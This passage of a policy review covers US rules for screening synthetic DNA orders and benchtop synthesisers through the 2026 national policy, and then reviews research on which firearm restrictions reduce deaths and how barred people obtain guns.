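HHS revised the guidance in October 2023 but kept it voluntary. By then, laboratories could readily convert one type of nucleic acid into another, and more of them had machines to make their own DNA, as the Federal Register's *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers and Users of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (2023) explains. The new version therefore covered RNA as well as DNA, and advised customers, resellers and equipment makers. It recommended verifying every recipient of a sequence of concern and recording each transfer, according to *Synthetic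 Nucleic Acid Screening* from ASPR, the HHS office responsible for emergency preparedness.

In April 2024 the White House science office (OSTP) made much of this advice a condition of federal research funding through its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024). President Biden's executive order on AI had called for the change, and the framework presented it as a way to manage the risks of AI while benefiting from synthetic biology. From 26 April 2025, scientists with federal money for life-science research were to buy only from suppliers that followed the framework. These suppliers would screen orders and customers, report suspicious orders, keep records for three years and protect their data. They would also post a public statement that they complied, which nobody had to verify. A customer could meet the requirement by finding this statement on the supplier's website, according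 to *Customers* (2025), a guide from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security.

The purchasing rule had only just taken effect when President Trump signed an executive order on 5 May 2025 telling officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. The deadline passed on 3 August with no new guidance, which left suppliers unsure which standards applied, according to the Arms Control Association's *Regulatory Gaps in Benchtop Nucleic Acid Synthesis Create Biosecurity Vulnerabilities*. The uncertainty lasted more than a year. In October 2026 a lawyer, Ram (2026), was still advising companies in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* about a change that the old framework had scheduled for 13 October. Companies were to start detecting sequences that were dangerous because of what they did, even if these resembled nothing on a government list, but the promised instructions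 had not appeared.

On 5 November 2026, the White House issued the replacement, the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening (NSTM-6). Recipients of federal life-science funding, and the organisations they pass it on to, must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the machines that make them, only from "Adherent Suppliers", which HHS will name on a public list. To qualify, a supplier must send each order of 50 or more nucleotides to a screening service that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. It must also verify its customers, report flagged orders to the authorities and keep records for at least eight years, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*.

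A funding recipient that breaks the rules can lose its money immediately and become ineligible for federal funding for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, an analysis by a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats. The policy also links compliance to the False Claims Act, which punishes fraud against the government, so claiming federal money while ignoring the rules could lead to a lawsuit. Suppliers face mainly commercial pressure, since those missing from the list can't sell to federally funded laboratories. The requirements take effect in stages over 340 days and will be fully in force in October 2027.

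| US measure | Who is bound | Who checks compliance | Shortest sequence to screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 guidance | Nobody; advice to suppliers | Nobody | 200 nucleotides |
| 2023 guidance | Nobody; advice to suppliers, customers and equipment makers | Nobody | 200, falling to 50 in October 2026 |
| 2024 framework | Recipients of federal life-science funding | Suppliers vouch for themselves | 200, falling to 50 in October 2026 |
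| 2026 policy | Recipients of federal life-science funding | NIST tests screening services and suppliers | 50 nucleotides |

Lowering the threshold subjects more orders to screening, but it also produces more false alarms, because a short sequence is more likely to resemble something dangerous by chance. The change in who checks compliance probably matters more. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese newspaper's account of *Science* magazine's coverage. Endy also doubted whether NIST would get the money to do so much work so quickly. NIST's duties under the policy depend on available funding, so verification could fall behind schedule even if suppliers cooperate.

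### What tests of screening have found

In a test made public in May 2024, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology obtained fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 36 of 38 DNA suppliers. In October 2025, Wittmann and colleagues reported in *Science* that screening software missed some AI-redesigned versions of dangerous proteins, and software makers had released fixes before the paper appeared, according to the Hindustan Times article *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*.

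The first result is more troubling because the 1918 virus had been on the select agent list for almost 20 years, and better software would not help at a company that doesn't use it or ignores its warnings. But this result reflects the voluntary system, since the 2024 framework's purchasing rule had not yet taken effect. NIST's planned tests of suppliers should show whether the newer rules have improved practice.

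The second result concerned a weakness in the software, which a few developers could fix for many suppliers at once. The researchers also worked on computers and did not show that the redesigned proteins would be harmful. But the fix covered the designs AI tools could produce at the time, so developers will have to keep testing and updating their software as those tools improve.

Neither test measures how many attacks screening prevents. No known attack has used a pathogen built from ordered DNA, but that could be because almost nobody has tried, or because the biology remains difficult even with the right DNA. The requirement to report flagged orders should at least give federal authorities a count of suspicious requests, which they have lacked. Most of these requests will probably come from legitimate scientists with incomplete paperwork, so the count will need careful interpretation.

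### Suppliers and customers outside the rules

The 2026 policy does not bind privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. A supplier with both federal and private customers may find it simplest to screen everyone, but nothing requires it to. A supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening. NTI points out that the policy encourages suppliers to screen all orders but gives no one the means to enforce this.

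Gammack writes that screening costs suppliers money, delays some orders and occasionally means turning business away, so a competitor that skips it may win the sale. Screening software has become cheaper, and *Competitive Compliance* (2026), from the Washington think tank AEI, lists several free programs, including the Common Mechanism and SecureDNA. But suppliers still have to pay staff to investigate the customers whose orders those programs flag.

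A few DNA suppliers that don't screen orders can undo much of the benefit of screening if an attacker knows which ones they are. Suppose that 80% of suppliers screen their orders and that each of these catches a dangerous order 90% of the time. An attacker who chose a supplier at random would be caught 72% of the time, but one who knew which suppliers didn't screen could order from them and never be caught.

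This explains an unusual aim in the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio's strategy for 2030, which is that an attacker shouldn't easily be able to tell which suppliers might let an order through. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) calls for policies and disclosures that leave enough uncertainty to achieve this. It also sets targets for more than 80% of suppliers to screen orders and customers, and for 90% to recognise sequences of concern in realistic tests. The aim of preserving uncertainty is hard to reconcile with public accountability. Buyers need a list of approved suppliers and outsiders want to see test results, but publishing either could help an attacker choose a supplier.

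Requiring every supplier to screen would remove most of this difficulty. Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, proposed this in the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act (S. 3741), which Cotton introduced on 29 January 2026. The bill would direct the Commerce Department to make suppliers screen both orders and customers, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. The Washington Examiner's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech* describes the bill as covering every supplier that sells to US customers, with audits and adversarial testing. The House has its own bipartisan bill, H.R. 10197. Both bills will lapse if they haven't passed by the time the current Congress ends in January 2027, and NTI wants the sponsors to merge them and pass the result early in the next Congress.

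Much of the industry that the bills would regulate supports them. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined DNA manufacturers, Nobel laureates and former security officials in an open letter calling for compulsory screening, according to *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), published by FAI, one of the letter's organisers. The companies would benefit from a law, though that doesn't make their argument wrong. A law would stop competitors from undercutting the DNA manufacturers that already screen, and it would give AI developers another safeguard that someone else operates.

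A law would also be harder to reverse. The advocacy group ARI warned in *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) that changes between administrations could weaken suppliers' incentive to invest in screening. The 18 months between Trump's order and the replacement policy support this warning, and a future president could revise the 2026 policy in the same way.

Neither the policy nor a US statute would determine the rules in other countries. Britain published voluntary screening guidance for suppliers and users in October 2024. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed binding rules as part of its Biotech Act, which needs the approval of the European Parliament and member governments to become law. These rules would cover sales throughout the European Union, including those to privately funded buyers.

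US rules could still influence foreign suppliers that want American customers. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that the conditions for selling to the US market may spread screening around the world without a treaty. This is most plausible for large exporters, since a supplier that sells only within its own country would lose little by ignoring American requirements.

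### Where information becomes matter

With screening, governments and companies put the control at the point where someone turns a sequence into a molecule, and they left the published genomes available. By the time horsepox drew attention to the problem, the smallpox sequence had been in public databases for more than 20 years, and scientists had good uses for it. Ram calls the companies that make these molecules the last checkpoint before a dangerous one exists. A more recent proposal, to keep some biological data out of the training of AI models, returns to restricting the information itself.

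The checkpoint works because making DNA takes equipment and chemicals that most people don't have, so they must go to a supplier who can see the order and refuse it. Secrecy would have had a worse chance than screening, because people can copy a file without anyone's help. Still, the 2024 test shows how poorly suppliers can screen orders.

*Benchtop synthesisers* weaken this arrangement because they make short pieces of DNA in the customer's own laboratory, so a scientist who owns one no longer has to send each order to a company. The manufacturer can check the buyer when it sells the machine, but the machine may then run for years, with different users and possibly a different owner. Without further safeguards, the control applies only to the sale of the machine and no longer to each order of DNA.

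The 2024 framework covered the sale of these machines. The 2026 policy goes further by requiring each machine to block any job that a verified screening service has not authorised. It allows limited offline use under conditions that NIST must approve. This restores the checkpoint that exists when a customer orders from a company, but only as long as the machine's owner can't disable it, so access control now depends partly on the security of the machine's software.

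The requirement applies only to new machines. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University told *Science* that many older ones remain in use and could be misused. The policy encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy the old machines back, but doesn't require them to, and owners can refuse. Gronvall also noted that scientists have many ways to alter an organism's DNA without synthesising it from scratch. Someone who already has a living sample could use those methods without placing an order that any supplier would screen, so DNA screening can supplement controls on samples but cannot replace them.

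## Which firearm restrictions reduce deaths?

Attacks with pathogens are too rare to judge pathogen controls by counting deaths. Guns provide far more data. In 2021, firearm injuries killed 48,830 people in the United States, and 54% of those deaths were suicides, according to *Firearm injury hospitalizations and handgun purchaser licensing laws*. States have also passed and repealed gun laws at different times, so researchers can compare states that changed their laws with states that didn't.

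Homicide and suicide respond to different controls. A records check mainly targets people likely to shoot someone else. It does little to prevent suicide, because most people at risk have no record that would bar them from buying a gun. A waiting period or a locked cabinet may keep a gun out of their reach until a crisis passes.

### Background checks at licensed dealers

US federal law bars certain people, called *prohibited persons*, from having guns. They include anyone with a felony conviction and anyone under certain domestic-violence restraining orders. Congress created much of the list in 1968, but for the next 25 years dealers in many states could rely on a form in which buyers declared themselves eligible. The Brady Handgun Violence Prevention Act, in force from February 1994, made those dealers wait up to five days while local officials checked the buyer's records.

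An FBI computer system replaced the waiting period in late 1998. The dealer submits the buyer's details and usually has an answer within minutes. If the FBI hasn't finished after three business days, the dealer may complete the sale anyway. Federal law doesn't require a check when a private owner sells a gun.

The Brady Act changed little in the 18 states that already checked handgun buyers. In *Homicide and Suicide Rates Associated With Implementation of the Brady Handgun Violence Prevention Act*, Ludwig and Cook (2000) compared the other 32 states with those 18 and the District of Columbia. They measured how death rates changed in each group between 1990–93 and 1994–97, then subtracted one change from the other. This method, called *difference-in-differences*, cancels out anything that affected both groups equally, such as a national fall in crime. It assumes that the groups would have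 followed similar trends without the law. Before 1994, their trends were roughly similar for adult victims but not for younger ones, so Ludwig and Cook concentrated on adults.

The study found no clear effect of the Brady Act on homicide. The adult gun homicide rate fell by 0.12 per 100,000 more in the 32 states that gained background checks than in the comparison group, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a fall of 1.12 to a rise of 0.88. The only clear change was a fall in gun suicides among people aged 55 and over, of 0.92 per 100,000, or about 6%. That fall was concentrated in the 27 states where the Act also lengthened the waiting period, which suggests that the delay mattered more than the check. The evidence for this is weak, though, because only five states gained checks without a longer wait, and the estimate for them is too imprecise to rule out a fall of the same size.

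A small effect on homicide would be easy to miss. An earlier California study found that people refused a handgun because of a felony conviction were later arrested for violence less often than people with felony arrests who were allowed to buy one. But only 3% of the arrests in either group were for homicide. Ludwig and Cook applied these results to the 44,000 people refused handguns in the Brady states in 1996 and predicted eight fewer homicides.

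The comparison could also have missed a benefit. Traffickers often moved guns from states with loose laws to states with strict ones, so the Brady Act might have reduced shootings in both groups of states. A difference-in-differences study can't detect an effect that both groups share.

### Checks on private sales

Surveys suggest that Americans get 28% to 43% of their guns from someone other than a licensed dealer (Charbonneau, McCort and colleagues, 2026, *A synthetic control study of the effects of comprehensive background check policies*). Some states have therefore extended background checks to private sales. California did so in 1991, when it also barred people convicted of violent misdemeanours from having guns.

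When one state changes its law, researchers have to decide what to compare it with. No other state closely resembles California, for example. *Synthetic Control Methodology for Examining Firearm Policy* (Degli Esposti, Wiebe and colleagues, 2022), a review of 17 gun-law studies, describes one solution, called a *synthetic control*. Researchers weight the states without the law so that their average death rate matches the past rate in the state that changed. They then use that weighted average to predict what the state's death rate would have been without the change. The difference between the predicted and actual rates is the estimated effect.

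Researchers check whether chance could have produced the gap by repeating the calculation for each comparison state as if it had passed the law. If gaps just as large often appear in those states, the real gap is weak evidence that the law had an effect. This test has limited power when there are few states. With 39 comparison states, the state that passed the law would have a one-in-40 chance of showing the largest gap even if the law did nothing.

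Castillo-Carniglia and colleagues (2019) compared California through 2000 with a synthetic California built from 32 states and found no clear effect on gun homicide or gun suicide. Gun suicides did fall, but so did suicides by other methods, which a gun law wouldn't explain. Indiana and Tennessee repealed their wider checks in 1998, and gun deaths didn't clearly change there either.

Charbonneau and colleagues studied gun robbery and gun assault, which are much more common than homicide, in five states that had widened their checks between 2013 and 2018. They again found no clear effect. Gun robberies averaged 0.5 more per 100,000 people than in the synthetic versions of these states, with an interval from 9.7 fewer to 8.4 more. Since the average rate was roughly 30, the interval includes a fall of almost a third. Only four to eight of the about 30 states eligible for the comparison received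 positive weights, so the comparison relied on few states.

The results were probably weak partly because many private sellers ignored the new rules. Background checks increased in Delaware and Oregon after their laws took effect, but did not clearly increase in Colorado or Washington. A 2019 survey found that 22% of gun owners in states that require checks on private sales had got their latest gun without one.

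Some studies that compare many states over time have linked wider background checks to lower homicide rates. These findings deserve some caution, because simulations show that the statistical models common in this field too often produce apparent effects for imaginary laws. Charbonneau and colleagues found the same problem in the conventional models they tested.

### Permits from a public authority

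A *permit-to-purchase law* requires a buyer to get a licence from the police or another public authority before buying a gun. The applicant often has to appear in person and give fingerprints. Connecticut adopted such a law for handguns in 1995, when it also made a safety course compulsory and raised the minimum age to 21. Missouri required handgun buyers to get a permit from the county sheriff until August 2007, when it repealed the law.

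A permit may work better than a background check at the counter because it gives officials more time to look at an applicant, it delays an impulsive purchase, and a private seller can easily ask to see it. It may also discourage straw purchases, since the buyer has to deal with the police first.

Rudolph and colleagues (2015) estimated that gun homicides in Connecticut were 40% lower in the permit law's first decade than in a synthetic control, a weighted average of other states. Homicides by other means showed no similar fall. McCourt and colleagues (2020) followed Connecticut until 2017 and estimated reductions of about 28% in gun homicides and 33% in gun suicides. They also estimated that repealing Missouri's permit law raised gun homicides by about 47% and gun suicides by about 23%. Pennsylvania and Maryland, which widened background checks without adding permits, showed no clear benefit.

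A single national trend can't easily explain the opposite results in Connecticut and Missouri, which is the best reason to take these studies seriously. *Universal Background Checks, Permit Requirements, and Firearm Homicide Rates* (Siegel, 2024) found the same pattern across 48 states. States that required permits had lower gun homicide rates, while universal checks alone made no clear difference.

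The size of the effect is much less certain. The 2015 study compared Connecticut with a weighted average of other states, and Rhode Island made up most of that average, so the estimate depends heavily on one small neighbouring state. A simpler comparison by the same researchers found a smaller fall. Estimates for suicide vary too. Crifasi and colleagues earlier estimated a 15% reduction in gun suicides in Connecticut and a 16% increase in Missouri, but a second statistical method did not reproduce the Missouri result.

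Missouri's bill repealing the permit requirement also gave people more legal protection for using deadly force in their homes and vehicles, and the state lowered the minimum age for carrying a concealed gun in 2011 and again in 2014. Any of these other changes could have increased deaths. Permits probably save lives, but we can't reliably estimate from either state how many they would save in another.

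### Machine guns since 1934

The US controls machine guns much more strictly than ordinary rifles and pistols. A machine gun keeps firing while the shooter holds down the trigger, whereas a semi-automatic gun fires one shot per pull. After the gangster violence of the Prohibition era, the National Firearms Act of 1934 required owners to register machine guns with the federal government and put a $200 tax on each transfer. That was roughly the price of a Thompson submachine gun at the time, but Congress never raised the tax for inflation.

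In May 1986 Congress stopped civilians from buying any machine gun made after that date. The government and its suppliers can still have new ones, but private buyers are limited to a fixed stock of roughly 176,000, which often sell for tens of thousands of dollars each. A buyer must submit fingerprints and a photograph, pass a background check and wait for federal approval.

Murders with lawfully registered machine guns are extremely rare, and published accounts usually list only a handful since the National Firearms Act began requiring registration in 1934. This is encouraging, but it is hard to tell how much the law contributed. It applied to the whole country at once, so no states can serve as a comparison group, and crime records from before 1934 are poor. Because of high prices and long waits, buyers also tend to be wealthy, patient collectors, who would probably commit few murders whatever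 they owned.

The machine-gun ban also leaves close substitutes on sale. In October 2017 a man in Las Vegas fired more than 1,000 rounds into a concert crowd, killing 60 people. He had fitted semi-automatic rifles with bump stocks, which use recoil to make a gun fire almost as fast as a machine gun. The federal government then banned bump stocks by reinterpreting the machine-gun law, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that the law did not cover them. People also get around the ban by using illegal parts to convert semi-automatic guns into machine guns.

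### Australia after Port Arthur

In April 1996 a gunman with semi-automatic rifles killed 35 people at Port Arthur, Tasmania. Within two weeks Australia's federal, state and territory governments agreed to ban semi-automatic rifles and shotguns, and pump-action shotguns, for most owners. They also agreed to require every gun owner to have a licence and a "genuine reason" to own a gun, which could be farming or sport but not self-defence. All guns had to be registered, and each purchase required a 28-day wait.

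The federal government bought back the newly banned guns with money from a temporary income tax increase. Owners handed in about 650,000, around a fifth of the national stock. The compulsory ban made this very different from the voluntary buybacks in some American cities, where people can sell an old gun to the police and buy a new one.

Chapman and colleagues (2006) counted 13 shootings that killed at least five people in the 18 years before the reform, and none in the following ten and a half. If such shootings had continued at random at the earlier average rate, the chance of a gap that long would have been about one in 2,000. But mass shootings may come in clusters, partly because killers copy one another, which would make long gaps more common. McPhedran and Baker (2011) pointed out that New Zealand had gone without a mass shooting for a similar period while allowing many semi-automatic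 guns. That comparison looks weaker since 2019, when a licensed owner used such guns to kill 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch.

The reform's effect on other gun deaths is harder to tell because they were already falling. Chapman and colleagues reported in 2016 that gun deaths fell by about 3% a year before the reform and by 4.9% a year afterwards. Homicides and suicides by other methods were rising before 1996 and then also began to fall. The reform can't easily explain that change, so the researchers concluded that they couldn't attribute the faster fall in gun deaths to the reform.

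Leigh and Neill (2010) tried to avoid this problem by comparing Australian states and territories. If the buyback saved lives, gun deaths should have fallen most where people handed in the most guns per head. They found this pattern and estimated that the buyback cut gun suicides by almost 80%, with no significant rise in suicides by other methods. Their estimate for gun homicides was similar but much less precise.

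An 80% reduction is surprisingly large for a buyback that removed a fifth of the guns. Leigh and Neill noted that the share of households with a gun nearly halved, which makes a large effect more plausible. But Australia has only eight states and territories, so one small state can have a large influence on the result. Tasmania handed in guns at a high rate, and its history was unusual because of the massacre.

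Other researchers got different results. Baker and McPhedran (2007) projected the earlier decline forwards and found no effect on gun homicide, while Lee and Suardi (2010) looked for sudden breaks in the death rates and found little evidence of any. Both approaches can miss a gradual improvement. Projecting a decline forwards also leaves less room over time for a law to show a benefit, since deaths can't fall below zero. In a study that Degli Esposti and colleagues review, Bartos and colleagues compared Australia with a synthetic control built from other countries and found a significant fall in homicide but not in suicide, almost the reverse of what Leigh and Neill could establish with confidence.

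Even a convincing estimate of the Australian reform's overall effect would not show which part of it worked, because Australia adopted a ban, a waiting period and the buyback at about the same time. Murphy and Morral (2026), in *Challenges and Prospects for Estimating Joint Effects of Gun Policies*, explain that researchers often study several laws together because they can't separate their effects. Some researchers count a place's gun laws, which treats a ban and a waiting period as interchangeable.

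On 14 December 2025, a father and son shot and killed 15 people at a Hanukkah event at Bondi Beach in Sydney. It was Australia's deadliest mass shooting since Port Arthur. The father had a gun licence and six registered guns. Australia's domestic intelligence agency had looked into the son's associates in 2019, but the father still received his licence in 2023. The 1996 system depended heavily on giving licences to the right people, and in this case it failed to do that.

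New South Wales, the state that includes Sydney, passed new laws within two weeks. They limit most owners to four guns, and farmers and some sport shooters to ten. They also restrict certain fast-firing models that the 1996 ban left available. In January 2026 the federal parliament authorised a national buyback and gave intelligence agencies a larger role in licence checks. Several states and territories initially objected to paying half the cost. Australians now own more than four million guns, more than before Port Arthur, although the population has grown faster. Researchers won't be able to tell for years whether the new limits reduce deaths.

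### How strong is the evidence overall?

The RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, has spent a decade reviewing studies of American gun laws. RAND (2026) published the fifth and final scheduled edition of its review in January, covering 207 studies and 18 types of policy. It expresses more confidence than earlier editions that permit laws reduce homicide. RAND grades evidence as limited, moderate or supportive, with supportive the strongest. Napoletano (2026), in *What 30 years of US gun policy research actually reveals*, reports these grades from the new edition:

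| Policy | Likely effect | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Background checks at dealers | Fewer gun homicides | Moderate |
| Checks extended to private sales | Fewer total homicides | Moderate |
| Permit-to-purchase laws | Fewer gun and total homicides | Limited |
| Permit-to-purchase laws | Fewer or less deadly mass shootings | Limited |
| Waiting periods | Fewer gun suicides and total homicides | Moderate |
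| Gun bans for people under domestic-violence restraining orders | Fewer killings of intimate partners | Moderate |
| Higher minimum age for buying a gun | Fewer gun suicides among young people | Supportive |
| Safe storage to keep guns from children | Fewer gun suicides, accidental shootings and gun homicides among young people | Supportive |

The grades reflect how many sound studies agree and are a poor guide to the size of the effect. Permits can have a lower grade than dealer checks despite larger estimated effects, because few states have adopted or repealed a permit law in recent decades. A low grade may also reflect too little good research. RAND's *Evidence About Effects of Gun Policies Grows* (2023) warned that policies with weak evidence "might well be quite effective".

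The moderate grade for checks on private sales is harder to reconcile with the individual studies of California, Indiana and Tennessee. The grade may be based more on studies that compare many states at once. The review covers research only through the end of 2024, so it doesn't include the five-state study by Charbonneau and colleagues. Despite the grades, the case for permits looks stronger for now than the case for extending checks to private sales without requiring permits.

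The two policies with the strongest evidence in the table limit young people's access to guns, and neither is designed to identify dangerous adults. They also deal, at least in part, with guns already in the home. That matters because people in the United States own between 265 million and 393 million guns, by RAND's 2023 figures, and a check on new purchases affects only a small part of that stock each year.

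### Do people switch to other weapons?

In 1968, the legal scholar Franklin Zimring found in Chicago police records that gun attacks killed about five times as often as knife attacks, although both tended to begin in similar quarrels. Many attackers also stopped while the victim was still alive. Zimring concluded that many of them had not firmly decided to kill, so whether the victim died depended heavily on which weapon was at hand. His findings count against the argument, often made by opponents of gun control, that a person who wants to kill will find another way.

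Philip Cook, who co-wrote the Brady study, found a similar pattern in robberies, where victims were about three times as likely to die if the robber had a gun as if he had a knife. Researchers call this the *instrumentality effect*. But people who mean to kill may choose guns, in which case the gap partly reflects their intentions.

Braga and Cook (2018) addressed this objection by comparing shootings in Boston that involved guns of different calibres. The odds of death were about 4.5 times as high with a large-calibre gun as with a small one, even though the attackers had fired a similar number of shots into similar parts of the body. More determined killers may prefer larger guns, but they would probably also have shot their victims more often or aimed better. This is good evidence that the weapon itself affects whether the victim dies.

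Criminologists such as Gary Kleck have argued that someone who can't get a handgun might use a rifle or shotgun instead, which is often deadlier. Many prisoners in a 1980s survey said they would do this. But the question was hypothetical, and a long gun is hard to conceal, so some might have gone without a gun in practice.

Death rates test more directly whether attackers switch to other weapons when laws restrict guns. Pooled results from 16 studies of US state laws suggest that other homicides offset almost none of the reduction in gun homicides. For every 100 fewer gun homicides, total homicides fell by about 99, with a 95% confidence interval from 76 to 122. Within that range, switching could cancel at most about a quarter of the benefit.

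Some of the evidence on suicide comes from outside gun policy. In the early 1960s, domestic gas was involved in more than 40% of suicides in England and Wales. Suppliers then replaced it with a much less poisonous kind for commercial reasons. Between 1963 and 1975, the annual number of suicides fell from 5,714 to 3,693, while suicide increased in most of Europe. Some people turned to other methods, but far too few to offset the decline.

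In 2006 the Israeli army stopped letting many soldiers take their rifles home at weekends. Suicides among soldiers fell by about 40%, mainly because fewer soldiers shot themselves at weekends, and suicides on weekdays did not rise. The number of suicides was small, and the army ran other prevention programmes at the time, but the timing of the fall fits the change in access well.

Many suicidal crises are short, and most people who survive an attempt do not later die by suicide. A person who switches to a less lethal method therefore has a better chance of living, even if a firearm restriction doesn't prevent the attempt. RAND reports that household gun ownership accounts for 60% of the variation in suicide rates between US states. This is only a correlation, and Alaska and Colorado have much higher suicide rates than other states with similar levels of ownership.

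Switching to other methods seems to reduce the benefit of some gun laws. In Ludwig and Cook's Brady study, non-gun suicides among older people rose by 0.38 per 100,000, which offset about 40% of the fall in gun suicides. Neither this rise nor the fall in total suicides was statistically distinguishable from zero, so the true offset could be much smaller or larger. The wider research is also poor. *Effectiveness of suicide means restriction*, an overview published in December 2025, found six systematic reviews of gun restrictions and rated five of them "critically low" in quality.

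People who plan a mass killing have more time to find a substitute for a gun than someone in a quarrel or a short crisis, so strict gun laws can't prevent every such attack. In Nice in 2016, a man killed 86 people, mainly by driving a lorry into a crowd. But substitutes often fail. Police said the Bondi attackers also threw home-made bombs into the crowd, none of which exploded.

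## How do barred people still get guns?

Few people who commit crimes with guns in the United States buy them in a shop. The best national figures come from *Source and Use of Firearms Involved in Crimes* (Alper and Glaze, 2019), a Bureau of Justice Statistics analysis of interviews with 24,848 prisoners in 2016. About a fifth of prisoners had a gun with them during the crime they were serving time for. Of those who gave its source, 43% had got it on the street or from the underground market, and 25% had bought, borrowed or received it from someone they knew or another individual. Another 6% had stolen it, and only 8% had got it from a licensed dealer.

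Most of that 8% said the dealer had run a background check, which they presumably passed. Some may have used false papers, but others probably had no disqualifying record at the time, and a records check can't stop someone's first serious offence.

The share of armed prisoners who used retail sources varies by crime. Judging by the survey's figures, roughly 14% of those convicted of homicide got their gun from a retail source, which includes pawn shops and gun shows, compared with about 4% of those convicted of robbery. All the survey's answers are self-reports by people who were caught, and some may have been protecting a supplier. "The street" also describes only the last seller, so it doesn't show how the gun got there.

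*Sources of guns to dangerous people* (Cook, Pollack and Parker, 2015) looks more closely at the last step, using interviews with 99 inmates of a Chicago jail in 2013. Only two had bought a gun at a gun store, according to the Chicago Maroon, a student newspaper. Most relied on family, acquaintances and fellow gang members. They were wary of strangers, who might be undercover police or might be selling a gun already used in a shooting. The sample was small, and Cook (2015) notes in *Observations on Underground Gun Markets* that the sheriff selected the inmates for their involvement with guns and gangs. A barred person without such contacts might find it much harder to get a gun, and a survey like this one would miss them.

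### Private sales, straw purchases and theft

The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), which enforces federal gun law, sees more of how guns first reach the illegal market. ATF's *Firearm Trafficking Channels and Methods Used* draws on a survey of its agents about investigations from 2017 to 2021. The agents identified at least one route in 8,373 cases. Some cases involved several routes, so the shares below overlap.

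| Route | Rule it avoids | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Unlicensed dealing | The seller's duty to hold a licence and check buyers | 40.7% |
| Straw purchase | The ban on the real recipient, because the dealer checks someone else | 39.5% |
| Theft from a licensed dealer | Any check on the recipient | 17.3% |
| Theft from a private owner | Any check on the recipient | 7.9% |
| Unlicensed making | Serial numbers and the check at the counter | 3.0% |
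| Trafficking by a licensed dealer | The dealer's own duties to check buyers and keep records | 1.6% |

Federal law doesn't require a background check for a *private sale*, which is a sale by someone who isn't in the gun business. The seller commits a crime only if they know, or have reason to believe, that the buyer is barred. Anyone who regularly buys and sells guns for profit needs a licence and must run background checks on customers. Unlicensed dealers do this while posing as private sellers, and investigators have to prove that they are in the gun business.

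In a straw purchase the dealer may follow every rule. For years, prosecutors had to charge the buyer with lying on the federal form about who the gun was for. In 2022 Congress made straw purchasing itself a federal crime, punishable by up to 15 years in prison in most cases.

Theft accounts for a larger share of ATF's cases than of the sources prisoners report for their guns, probably because many thieves resell the guns they steal. ATF's figure for thefts from private owners may still be too low, because ATF has no direct jurisdiction over those thefts and its agents would see fewer of them. ATF's percentages are also shares of investigations, not of guns, and a single trafficking ring may move hundreds of guns.

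Corrupt dealers appeared in almost 9% of the cases in ATF's previous trafficking report, from 2000. ATF suggests that better screening and regulation of dealers may explain the fall to under 2%, though the two reports used different methods. If ATF is right, licensing has worked fairly well on the sellers it covers, and most of the remaining diversion involves people ATF does not license.

### What a serial number does after a sale

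Licensed manufacturers must put a serial number on each gun, and dealers must record who buys it. When police recover a gun, they can ask ATF to trace it. The United States has no national register of gun owners, so ATF follows the gun from the manufacturer through any wholesaler to the dealer, who looks up the buyer. Dealers who close down must send their records to ATF. In 2022 and 2023, ATF used these records to complete 46% of requested traces, according to its *Crime Gun Tracing Updates and New Analysis*.

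ATF identified the first buyer for about 80% of the 515,121 crime guns that police recovered in 2023 and submitted for tracing. A trace usually ends with that buyer, because federal law doesn't require private owners to record a resale. Among the guns from 2022 and 2023 for which ATF knew both the buyer and the person who had the gun when police found it, the two were different people in 81% of cases.

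The first buyer can still be a useful lead. If police recover a gun soon after its sale, the buyer may have been acting for someone else. ATF treats recovery within three years of sale as a possible sign of trafficking, and about half the guns traced to a buyer in 2023 were recovered that soon. If one buyer's name turns up in several traces, investigators may have found a straw purchaser. Tracing can help close a supply route, but only after some of the guns have reached criminals.

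Of the crime guns traced to a buyer between 2017 and 2023, police recovered 72% in the state where a dealer had sold them. Guns from states with looser laws can be a serious problem for a state with strict ones, but they aren't the main source of crime guns nationally. However, police decide which guns to trace, and ATF's *National Firearms Commerce and Trafficking Assessment* warns that traced guns are not a random sample of those used in crime.

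### Kits without serial numbers

Federal law has long let people who may own guns make them for their own use without adding a serial number. Few people did so when it took skill and machinery. Then companies began selling kits containing an almost finished *frame* or *receiver*, the part that federal law treats as the firearm. The sellers argued that an unfinished frame wasn't yet a firearm and so required no serial number or background check, which meant a barred person could order a kit by mail.

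These weapons became known as "ghost guns". ATF calls them privately made firearms, a category that also includes 3D-printed guns and the small devices that convert a semi-automatic gun into a machine gun. Police submitted 1,629 suspected examples for tracing in 2017 and 27,490 in 2023, according to ATF's *Privately Made Firearms Updates and New Analysis*. Their share of all traced crime guns rose from about 0.5% to 5.3%. Part of the increase came from police learning to recognise and report them, but many departments still didn't submit all the ones they found.

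The federal government tried to close this route with a rule, in effect from August 2022, that treated kits a buyer could readily turn into a gun as firearms. Manufacturers had to put serial numbers on the components and buyers had to pass a background check, according to The Trace (2024), a news site that covers gun violence. Licensed dealers also had to add a serial number to any home-made gun they took into stock. The rule did not stop people from making guns at home.

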